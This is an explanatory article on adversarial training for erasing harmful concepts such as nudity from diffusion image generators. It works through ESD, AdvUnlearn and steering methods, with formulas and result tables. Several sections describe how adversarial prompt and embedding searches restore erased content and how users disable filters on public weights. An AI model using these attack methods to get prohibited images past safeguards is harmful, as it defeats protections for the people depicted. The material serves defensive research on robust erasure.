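# Adversarial training against harmful image generation: how it works and where it fails

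## How does an image generator come to make harmful images, and where can it be stopped?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most safety research on these models concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. They learn from enormous collections of captioned images, and in the process they learn to draw content their developers don't want, such as pornography, gore and racist caricature. Adversarial training is one way to build resistance into the model. The developer attacks the current version, finds inputs that still produce the unwanted content, corrects the model on those inputs, and attacks again. The idea comes from older work on image classifiers. In image generators, it usually builds on concept erasure, also called unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no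 longer draws a chosen concept.

Both techniques work on the same quantity, the noise that the model predicts at each step.

### From noise to picture

Each step of training a diffusion model, as described in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), mixes an image from the training data with random noise, in proportions set by a randomly drawn timestep $t$. At a small $t$ the image is almost intact, and at the largest $t$ hardly any of it remains. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the noise it predicted and the noise that was added. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this squared error, obtained by dropping the weights from a more complicated formula. Without the weights, nearly clean images count for less, so training focuses more on the harder, noisier ones.

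To make a new picture, the model begins with pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats until an image is left.

Running a diffusion model directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the model on a compressed version of the image instead, called the latent. An encoder shrinks the image (for example, by a factor of 8 per side, from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64), the diffusion model works on the small version, and a decoder converts the result back to a full-size image. Stable Diffusion, the open model on which researchers have tested most erasure methods, uses this design.

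The same paper explains how the prompt gets in. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for its words. The denoiser, the part that predicts the noise and in these models a network called a U-Net, reads the embeddings through layers known as cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image yields a query, and each piece of the prompt yields a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value flows into that location:

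$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compute the keys and values from the prompt's embeddings, and some erasure methods edit only these two. With the prompt included, the training loss reads

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

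Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the prompt, $\tau$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples.

A model with this loss alone follows its prompts rather loosely. The remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

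$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right],\qquad \alpha>1$$

Suppose the model predicts noise of 0.2 for one entry of the latent without the prompt and 0.8 with it. The prompt contributes the difference, 0.6. With a guidance strength $\alpha$ of 7.5, the model removes noise as if it had predicted 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied, because they cluster around the prompt's most typical meaning. The difference between the two predictions is important for what follows because it isolates a concept inside the model without anyone having to identify which parameters store it.

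Newer generators that use flow matching, such as Stable Diffusion 3, predict a velocity (the direction in which the noisy latent should move) instead of the noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original ESD erasure method, described below, incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses an adapted version that applies the same arithmetic to velocities.

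The other, larger departure is the autoregressive model, which produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, as a chatbot produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes such a model, which takes in any combination of text, audio, image and video. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the model's built-in image generation with the earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, and lists the ability to transform an uploaded image among the new risks. According to the addendum, the generator can also use everything else the chat model has learned. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds a mode in which the system reasons and searches the web before generating an image. Erasure formulas written for noise predictions do not apply directly to a model that predicts pieces of an image in sequence. A request may also now consist of a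 photograph and a short instruction, neither of them objectionable on its own.

### Where the harmful images come from

The training loss does not distinguish permissible images from impermissible ones. It falls whenever the network gets better at predicting noise on any image in the collection, and collections gathered from the web contain many images that nobody deliberately chose. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists toxicity, social biases and copyrighted material among the things that models absorb this way.

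A model can produce such content even when the user doesn't ask for it. A common test set, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), holds 4,703 prompts, many of which never mention anything explicit. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran all of them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an automatic nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the resulting images, about 17%. Some innocuous wording is associated with nudity in the training data, and the model reproduces that association. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* deals with another kind of harmful image, pictures that are unobjectionable except for the offensive text rendered inside them.

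Some images, most clearly sexual images of children, break the rules whatever their caption, purpose or audience. Whether other images break them depends on context that the image doesn't show. The same realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs could be a still for a satirical film or a fabricated news photograph. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* names convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events as a risk that grows with realism. It also describes a check that examines an uploaded image together with the instruction, because an edit may be malicious only when the two are combined. The card's catch-all category includes religious satire and compromising depictions of real people.

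Training can make a denoiser unlearn nudity, but it can't remove nudes made to humiliate somebody while keeping consensual ones. The denoiser receives a noisy latent, a timestep and a prompt, and none of these inputs indicates whether the person in the picture consented or where the picture will appear.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can intervene in the training data, at the prompt, in the model itself, or on the finished image. Whether users can remove these safeguards depends on who has the model's parameters, usually called its weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users see only the images the company lets through. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines and delete any safeguard that isn't built into the weights.

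Filtering the training data is the earliest way to intervene. For example, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on a version of LAION, a collection of five billion web images, after filtering out explicit pictures. Gandikota and colleagues put the computation at 150,000 GPU-hours, which few organisations could afford to repeat each time a new problem turned up. On the I2P prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Users also complained that picture quality had dropped, but it is uncertain whether filtering was the cause, because repeating the training with only the filter changed would be so expensive. The advantage of filtering is that its effect is built into the weights, so copies of the model keep it.

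A prompt filter stops a request before the model generates an image. It may be a list of banned words or, as at OpenAI, a language model that checks the request against the rules. It takes little compute, can tell the user that the request was refused, and can consider the user's stated intent, which an image does not show. But it checks only the words, and the I2P result shows that harmless words sometimes produce harmful images. Pham and colleagues also point to adversarial prompts, which are chosen or altered to make a protected model produce what it should withhold.

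An image filter checks the generated image, so it works with any generator and can catch a nude that an innocent prompt produced. But it checks the image without its context, and it sometimes blocks harmless images and misses harmful ones. The first Stable Diffusion included such a filter, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public.

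The remaining option is to change the trained model itself. When the weights are public, this and data filtering are the only options that still operate on the user's machine. Changing the model takes far less compute than retraining it, but a change to the weights affects everything the model generates.

Hosted services combine these layers. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes filtered training data, a check on the request, and a monitor that screens incoming text and images and then the finished picture. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a successor, version 2.6.) The company tested these safeguards together, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With its larger model, Sunburst, 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content led to a safe picture and the filters blocked 11.9%. For sexual content, only 10.4% led to a safe picture and the filters blocked 89.1%.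 In both categories well under 1% got through. The test set is OpenAI's own, automated labels decided what counted as a violation, and the blocked share appears to include requests refused before any drawing began, so the figures don't measure what the model would have drawn without the filters. Still, a service that blocks nine in ten sexual prompts depends heavily on software around the model, and that protection is lost when someone publishes the weights.

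### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues call their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Much of the later work on adversarial training starts from its formula.

They begin with the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have. Let $P^*(x)$ be the probability that the original model produces image $x$, and $P^*(c|x)$ the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c$. The edited model should satisfy

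$$P(x)\propto\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

An image that clearly shows the concept has a large denominator, so the edited model rarely produces it. Suppose the original model produces two images equally often, and one has a 0.9 probability of showing nudity while the other has a 0.01 probability. With $\eta$ = 1, the edited model produces the second image 90 times as often as the first. A larger $\eta$ widens the gap.

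The original model has no part that outputs $P^*(c|x)$, so the next step is to get rid of it. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c|x)=P^*(x|c)P^*(c)/P^*(x)$. Insert this, take logarithms, and take the gradient with respect to the image. The term $P^*(c)$ drops out because it does not depend on $x$, which leaves

$$\nabla\log P(x)=\nabla\log P^*(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P^*(x|c)-\nabla\log P^*(x)\right]$$

Each term on the right is a direction in which images become more probable, either in general or given the concept. A diffusion model supplies exactly these directions: at a given noise level, its noise prediction approximates the gradient times a fixed negative factor. The factor is the same in every term and cancels. Replacing gradients with noise predictions gives the ESD target:

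$$\text{target}=\epsilon_0-\eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0)$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the noise that the original model predicts without a prompt for a partly denoised image $x_t$, and $\epsilon_c$ is its prediction for the same image with the concept $c$ as the prompt. In words, the target is the unprompted prediction minus $\eta$ times the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. It is the guidance formula with the sign turned round.

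In the earlier example, the unprompted prediction is 0.2, the prediction with the word for the concept is 0.8, and $\eta$ is 1, so the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. A target of 0.2 would only train the model to ignore the word. ESD's target is 0.6 below the unprompted prediction, as far below it as the prediction with the word was above it.

Training then pulls the model's prompted prediction towards the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss out in full:

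$$L_{ESD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\text{target}\|_2^2\,\right]$$

At the start the model being edited is identical to the original and predicts 0.8, so it misses by 1.2 and the squared error is 1.44. Each update shrinks the miss. Once the prediction has reached −0.4, ordinary guidance works against the concept: with $\alpha$ at 7.5 the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, where the original model gave 4.7. (This assumes that the unprompted prediction has stayed at 0.2, which the loss does not enforce.)

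The procedure uses two copies of the model. It needs no training pictures because the training signal comes entirely from what the original model has already learned about the concept. The copy being trained partly generates an image of the concept. The frozen original then predicts the noise in that partial image twice, once with the concept's name and once without it. The two predictions determine a target, and one training step moves the first copy towards it. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one example per step.

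Erasing a concept also requires choosing which parameters to change. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, which ties the erasure to the wording of the prompt and suits an artist's name. The ESD-u variant, which changes the other layers instead, was used for nudity because nudity turns up even when the prompt does not mention it. The choice also matters for other kinds of harm. When *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* applied ESD-x to offensive lettering, it suppressed the offensive words poorly, and higher learning rates ruined the model's ability to write anything meaningful in a picture.

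### What the measurements say

The attack success rate (ASR), one of three figures that recur in this literature, is the share of attack attempts that yield a prohibited image, so lower is safer. If 100 attempts produce 20 such images, the ASR is 20%. A classifier, model or person decides which images count as prohibited, and errors in those decisions affect the ASR.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far generated images differ as a group from real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the average and the spread of the two groups:

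$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. Lower is better. A model could score well on FID while ignoring its prompts altogether, which is why researchers also report the CLIP score. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and texts in a common space, and the score is the similarity between a picture and its prompt in that space. Higher is better.

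ESD with $\eta$ = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 on the I2P prompts, a much larger drop than Stable Diffusion 2.0 achieved by retraining on filtered data. Raising $\eta$ removed more nudity but also damaged unrelated images. Gandikota and colleagues measured the damage by using the edited models to generate ten kinds of everyday object and checking whether a classifier still recognised them.

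| $\eta$ | Target in the worked example | Nudity erased | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | −1.6 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | −5.8 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 increased erasure by nine percentage points and made the damage almost five times as large. Part of the reason is that the target of −5.8, shown in the second column, is far from anything the original model would predict at that point, and forcing the parameters to produce it disturbs other predictions that depend on them.

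The quality scores show a milder effect. FID improved slightly, from 14.50 for the original model to 13.68 at $\eta$ = 1, but worsened to 17.27 at $\eta$ = 3. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from the comparison photographs, which contain no nudity. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. Real photographs scored 0.1561 against their own captions, lower than any of the models, so small differences on this scale mean little. FID values are also hard to compare across experiments. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 16.7 for the same original model and 18.18 for ESD, a slight loss in quality instead of a slight improvement.

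Erasing whole classes of object was less precise. Across ten classes, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell on average from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were hard to erase. The edited model stopped drawing the crosses but kept drawing the buildings, and the classifier still recognised 54.2% of them. An erasure method can evidently remove a concept's most recognisable feature and leave the rest, which would be worrying if the concept were a violent or hateful scene.

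### Editing in one step, and steering without editing

ESD reaches its target by many small updates. A second family of methods computes the new weights directly. The idea is to change the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which carry the prompt into the image, so that the embedding of the unwanted concept $c_e$ gives the same output as that of a harmless substitute $c_a$, while a list of concepts $c_p$ to preserve keeps its old output. Pham and colleagues write the objective as

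$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_{c_e}\|W'\tau(c_e)-W\tau(c_a)\|_2^2+\sum_{c_p}\|W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\|_2^2$$

where $W$ is the old matrix and $W'$ the new one. The expression is quadratic in $W'$, so setting its derivative to zero yields the solution in one calculation, with no images and no noise. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs both kinds side by side: the best-known closed-form method, UCE, needs a single update for each erasure request where ESD gets 200 training iterations.

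Speed has drawbacks here too. If the embeddings of the erased and preserved concepts point in different directions, one matrix can satisfy both sums. If they overlap, it can satisfy them only partly. Pham and colleagues give the example that erasing "man" weakens "woman", because the two share faces, bodies and much else. Editing only the route from the prompt also doesn't stop the model from drawing nudity unprompted.

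Steering changes the picture as it is generated, without changing the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third term to the guidance formula. It predicts the noise for a text describing unsafe content, takes the difference between that and the unprompted prediction, and subtracts a multiple of the difference. The arithmetic is close to ESD's, but SLD repeats it for every picture. A service can therefore change the list of unsafe descriptions in an afternoon, though a user with the code can delete the extra term.

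Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, combined steering with erasure by applying it to models unlearned with a method called DUO. On 95 adversarial prompts for nudity, DUO alone kept 92.6% of the images free of nudity at one setting. Adding SLD raised this to 93.7%, while adding SAFREE, another steering method, lowered it to 84.2%. In a violence test, SLD raised the share of safe images from a lightly unlearned model from 18.7% to 58%, but it also moved the images further from those of the original model. Somewhat stronger unlearning with DUO alone gave 61.3% at nearly the same distance, so steering had no advantage over more unlearning in that test.

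Their explanation is that an unlearned model no longer responds to the explicit words on which steering relies. With ESD, the effect could in principle be worse. In the worked example, the erased model predicts −0.4 for the concept and 0.2 without a prompt. Steering subtracts the difference, −0.6, which adds 0.6 and pushes the picture back towards what the erasure removed. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, since the experiments used DUO, not ESD.

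These methods all rely on a short list of words. ESD's loss changes the model's prediction for one description of the concept and does not control what the model does with descriptions that nobody listed. Pham and colleagues found that a model still generates a concept with high probability after they add random noise to the prompt's embedding, so a concept occupies a region of the embedding space around its name. Zhang and colleagues report an attack that searched for altered prompts and brought nudity back in 73.24% of attempts, although Gandikota and colleagues had claimed that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights.

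### Training against an attacker

Image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. A network that labels photographs correctly can mislabel them when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Training it on more ordinary photographs does not help much, because they almost never contain those particular changes.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the problem into a contest between two players:

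$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and picks, from a set $S$ of permitted changes, the change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's error $L$ as large as possible. In the outer minimisation, the defender picks the parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case error small on average. Ordinary training has only the outer minimisation.

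Neither the attacker nor the defender can solve its half of the problem exactly, so training alternates between them. The attacker starts at a random point within the permitted range and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the error, returning to the range whenever a step leaves it. The defender then makes one ordinary training update on the altered image. After each update, the attack starts again from scratch, because changes that caused errors with the old parameters may not cause them with the new ones. This repetition distinguishes adversarial training from adding a fixed batch of known attacks to the training data.

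The resulting network kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. Its accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 46%. That was an advance at the time, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify only ordinary images correctly.

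If the worst-case error over $S$ is small, no change in $S$ will fool the network, but this formula guarantees nothing about changes outside $S$. For classifiers, a natural choice of $S$ is the set of changes that alter each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, so the picture looks the same to a person and the correct label stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues apply the two-player problem to image generators, with the eraser as defender and the adversarial prompt as attacker. The defender can use ESD's loss, applied to the attacker's latest prompt instead of the concept's name. The set of changes the attacker is permitted to make is much harder to adapt. Two prompts that differ by one word can describe entirely different pictures, and two that share no words can describe the same one, so limiting how much of the text the attacker may change does not identify the prompts that lead to a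 harmful image.

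## How does adversarial training work on an image generator?

AdvUnlearn, a method from Zhang and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by judging an input by its effect on the model instead of its wording. An input counts as an attack if it makes the erased model predict the noise that the original model predicts for the forbidden concept.

Zhang and colleagues presented AdvUnlearn at NeurIPS in December 2024. They describe it as the first systematic study of adversarial training for concept erasure in diffusion models, though an earlier method, Receler, had already used adversarial training on small modules added to the denoiser. AdvUnlearn examines why the most direct way of combining adversarial training with concept erasure goes wrong, and which part of the model to train instead. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the most detailed ones erase nudity.

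### Two linked problems

In the contest that Mądry and colleagues set up for classifiers, both players compete over the same number, the classifier's error. In AdvUnlearn each player has a separate loss. The attacker looks for

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c_e}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c_e,t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where $c_e$ is the name of the concept to erase, $c'$ is an altered version of it, $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\theta$ for those of the model in training. The defender then solves

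$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)$$

where $\ell_u$ is an unlearning loss, evaluated at the input that the attacker found. Because $c^*$ depends on $\theta$, every correction to the model changes the attacker's best answer. Mathematicians call a pair of problems nested in this way bi-level optimisation. The min-max formula for classifiers is the special case in which the two losses are exact opposites.

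In the ESD example, the erased model predicts −0.4 for the concept's plain name and the original model predicts 0.8, so the attack loss is (−0.4 − 0.8)² = 1.44. If the search finds an altered input for which the erased model predicts 0.7, the attack loss falls to (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. If the predictions stay this close through all the denoising steps, the erased model will draw almost the same picture as the original model.

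The formula also needs a definition of "near". Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker either to change a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) or to make small changes to their embeddings. During training, they keep the concept's name and put one extra embedding in front of it. This embedding does not have to correspond to a real word, so the search can adjust it gradually by following the gradient of the attack loss. But training covers only inputs of this form, and only tests can establish how far the resistance extends to other prompts.

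### What the model learns at the attacked input

The unlearning loss has two terms:

$$\ell_u(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{ESD}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\tilde c,t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The first is ESD's loss with the adversarial input in place of the concept's name. In the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues give in their appendix, the replacement applies to the whole of that loss, including the target:

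$$\text{target}=\epsilon_0-\eta\,(\epsilon_{c^*}-\epsilon_0)$$

So the frozen original model also receives the adversarial input, and $\epsilon_{c^*}$ is its prediction for that input. If it predicts 0.8, as it does for the plain name, the target is −0.4, the same as in ordinary ESD with $\eta$ = 1. The model in training currently predicts 0.7, so it misses the target by 1.1.

However, the attacker's search only takes the model in training into account, so the extra embedding may weaken the original model's response. If that response drops to 0.5, the target becomes 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, and the correction is weaker. If it drops to 0.2, the response without any prompt, the target is also 0.2, and training only teaches the model to ignore the input. Leaving the concept's name in the input should make such cases less common, because the original model still receives the name.

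The second term helps preserve the model's ability to generate ordinary images by penalising it for departing from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts. Each such prompt, written $\tilde c$, comes from a list called the retain set. If the original predicts 0.5 for a harmless prompt and the edited model predicts 0.6, the squared difference is 0.01. The weight $\gamma$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.3 for nudity, reduces its contribution to 0.003. The retain set needs only text, because the original model supplies the target predictions.

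### One training iteration

An iteration starts with random numbers in the extra embedding. The frozen original model partly generates an image of the concept, and the model in training predicts the noise in that image with the altered input as its prompt. The search compares this prediction with the original model's prediction for the concept and changes the embedding slightly to bring the two closer. It does this 30 times. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that AdvUnlearn generates a new noisy image for each step, which adds to the computation.

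After the 30th step, the defender draws five prompts at random from the retain set, which contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, adds up the two loss terms and updates the parameters once. The program then discards the adversarial embedding and begins the next iteration with new random numbers.

Zhang and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, so a full run takes 30,000 search steps to make 1,000 corrections and uses each retain prompt about 20 times.

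Adversarial training works only as well as its search for attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the errors it reached were tightly clustered, which suggests that a much stronger attack of the same kind would have been hard to find. AdvUnlearn's search is at a disadvantage because each step estimates the attack loss from one noisy image at one noise level, while the actual loss is an average over all noisy images and noise levels.

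Yin and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut on partly erased models, using searches of ten steps. One search used ten samples per step, and the other used a single new sample each time, as AdvUnlearn does. They generated images from the inputs each search found and used CLIP score to measure how well the images matched a description of the concept. For nudity, the ten-sample search scored 26.16 and the single-sample search scored 23.35. For Van Gogh's style, the scores were almost equal, at 27.27 and 27.24. AdvUnlearn takes 30 steps instead of ten, which may narrow the gap, but it probably still trains on weaker nudity attacks than a search with more samples per step would find.

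### The price in image quality

Zhang and colleagues tested the erased models with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that several of them had developed earlier. It searches with a different objective from the one used in training, so the test doesn't simply repeat the training attack. The prompts came from the I2P collection (142, according to Yin and colleagues), and an automatic detector checked the images for nudity. To compute FID, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images from captions of everyday photographs.

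| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with a retain set (AdvUnlearn) | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Adversarial training on its own lowered the attack success rate by almost 30 percentage points. It also damaged ordinary images badly. ESD had raised FID by about 1.5 over the original model, and adversarial training raised it by nearly 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD's loss concerns only the concept to remove, so nothing in it protects other images when adversarial training adds to the pressure. (The figure of 43.48% does not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 142, as the others in the table do, so this version may have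 faced a slightly different test.)

The retain set brought FID back to 19.88, but most of the added resistance to attacks disappeared. Attacks succeeded on 92 of 142 prompts, compared with 104 for plain ESD, which is a small improvement given the extra computation.

The two terms work against each other because they act on the same parameters. In a simplified case with a single parameter $w$ that starts at 0, the best value might be −1 for erasure and 0 for ordinary images. With squared penalties, training minimises $(w+1)^2+\gamma w^2$, which is smallest at $w=-1/(1+\gamma)$. Without a retain term, the parameter moves all the way to −1. It stops at −0.77 when $\gamma$ is 0.3 and at −0.5 when $\gamma$ is 1.

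A real model has so many parameters that some changes could serve both erasure and retention. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that the gradients of the two objectives pointed in partly opposite directions during many training iterations, so a step that improved one would tend to worsen the other. This is only indirect evidence about AdvUnlearn, because the retention term in *AEGIS* measures how far the parameters have moved from their original values, not performance on a retain set.

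Li and colleagues also suggest why robust erasure needs such large changes. They compared the noise the model predicts for "nudity" and for four related words. Erasing "nudity" with ESD clearly changed the prediction for a close synonym but had little effect on the three more loosely related words. Removing the whole group by erasing one word more strongly requires large changes to parameters that other concepts also depend on.

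Later work has not eliminated the conflict. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that methods built specifically for robustness resist attacks better than its own method but significantly degrade the images they are supposed to preserve.

### Training the text encoder instead

Earlier erasure methods usually changed the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues tried training the text encoder instead, partly because it has fewer parameters, so training can converge sooner, and because other models might be able to reuse it. They also cite earlier research that attributed much of the control over a picture's content to the text encoder.

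The program computes the same loss from the denoiser's predictions, but it keeps the denoiser fixed and uses the loss to update the encoder. The encoder learns to turn an adversarial input into an embedding from which the denoiser does not generate nudity.

With this change, attacks succeeded on 30 of 142 prompts instead of 92. FID also improved slightly, from 19.88 to 19.34. The choice of component mattered far more than adding adversarial training and a retain set to the denoiser.

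Even fewer attacks succeeded against plain ESD on the text encoder, just five, without any adversarial training. But its FID was 59.10, more than three times the original model's. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, and ESD's loss does not preserve how the encoder handles harmless prompts. A model that generates poor images for every prompt will also seldom generate a convincing nude, so few attacks on it will succeed.

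This problem was extreme in other experiments. Attacks succeeded only 7.04% and 2.11% of the time against ScissorHands and EraseDiff, two erasure methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and their images looked much alike whatever the prompt. Yin and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. When they removed either of two terms that limit the damage in their own method, the attack success rate fell to zero and FID rose to about 90. They call such a model "trivially robust". An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of image quality from the same model.

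Even among usable models, AdvUnlearn did not have the lowest attack success rate. SalUn, another method, held it to 11.27%, but with an FID of 33.62, so AdvUnlearn offers a much better compromise when judged by FID. AdvUnlearn compares less favourably on CLIP score, which fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.302 for ESD and 0.290 for AdvUnlearn, close to SalUn's 0.287. Yin and colleagues remeasured the original, ESD and AdvUnlearn and found the same order, with scores of 31.34, 30.12 and 29.30 on a scale 100 times larger.

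One plausible explanation is that the unchanged denoiser still produces realistic images, which keeps FID low, while the altered encoder passes on the prompt less accurately. Differences in CLIP score are hard to translate into visible faults. Still, the robust model will probably follow harmless prompts somewhat less closely, which FID does not measure.

Comparisons with AdvUnlearn also depend on whether a researcher uses the version that trains the denoiser or the one that trains the text encoder. Li and colleagues list AdvUnlearn with an attack success rate of 64.79% and an FID of 19.34, but in Zhang and colleagues' results, the attack success rate is for the denoiser version and the FID is for the text encoder version.

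### How much depends on the settings

The retain weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between resistance and quality. At 0.1, attacks succeeded 13.18% of the time and the CLIP score was 0.282. At 0.7, the score recovered to 0.300, but the attack success rate almost tripled to 36.63%. No setting in that range gave both the lowest success rate and the highest CLIP score, and Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise. A developer who weighs the harms differently could reasonably choose another value.

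The contents of the retain set matter almost as much. Zhang and colleagues built prompt lists of equal size from the object names in two image collections, ImageNet and COCO, and tried each list with and without a filter. The filter, a large language model, removed prompts that didn't mention nudity but were likely to produce nude images.

| Source of the retain prompts | Filter | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
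|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Without the filter, the retain term can train the model to preserve some of what the other term is meant to erase. For the COCO list, filtering cut successful attacks from 54 prompts to 30. Although the list is meant to protect image quality, a careless choice of harmless prompts more than doubled the attack success rate.

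The position of the adversarial embedding also made a difference. Placing it in front of the concept's name gave 21.13%, replacing the name with it gave 36.63%, and adding it to the name's own embedding gave 45.07%. The algorithm's target may explain the gap between the first two results, because without the name the original model may respond less strongly to the adversarial input and so provide a weaker correction. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it does not account for the even weaker result from adding the embeddings.

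For nudity, resistance grew as training covered more layers of the text encoder, though the CLIP score fell slightly. Training only the early layers did not give enough protection. For artistic styles and objects, training only the first layer was enough, which suggests that nudity is harder to isolate.

### The cost of searching for attacks

With 30 search steps, one iteration took 78.57 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, so a thousand iterations take about 21.8 hours. That is far less time than retraining on filtered data takes, but those iterations remove only one concept.

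The faster version makes only one search step, using a technique that researchers developed for classifiers, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{atk}(\theta,c_e+\delta_0)\right)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random starting embedding, $\ell_{atk}$ is the attack loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the plus sign means the embedding goes in front of the concept's name. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the embedding would strengthen the attack. The formula keeps only this direction and moves every number by the same amount. This single step would be a good substitute for the full search if the attack loss were nearly linear around the starting point. Mądry and colleagues had already noted shortcomings in classifiers trained against such one-step attacks.

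The one-step version of AdvUnlearn took 12.13 seconds per iteration, or about 3.4 hours for the full run, saving more than 18 hours. The attack success rate rose from 21.13% to 28.87%, which is 11 more prompts out of 142, and FID rose from 19.34 to 19.92. This loss of resistance is far smaller than the loss from training the denoiser instead.

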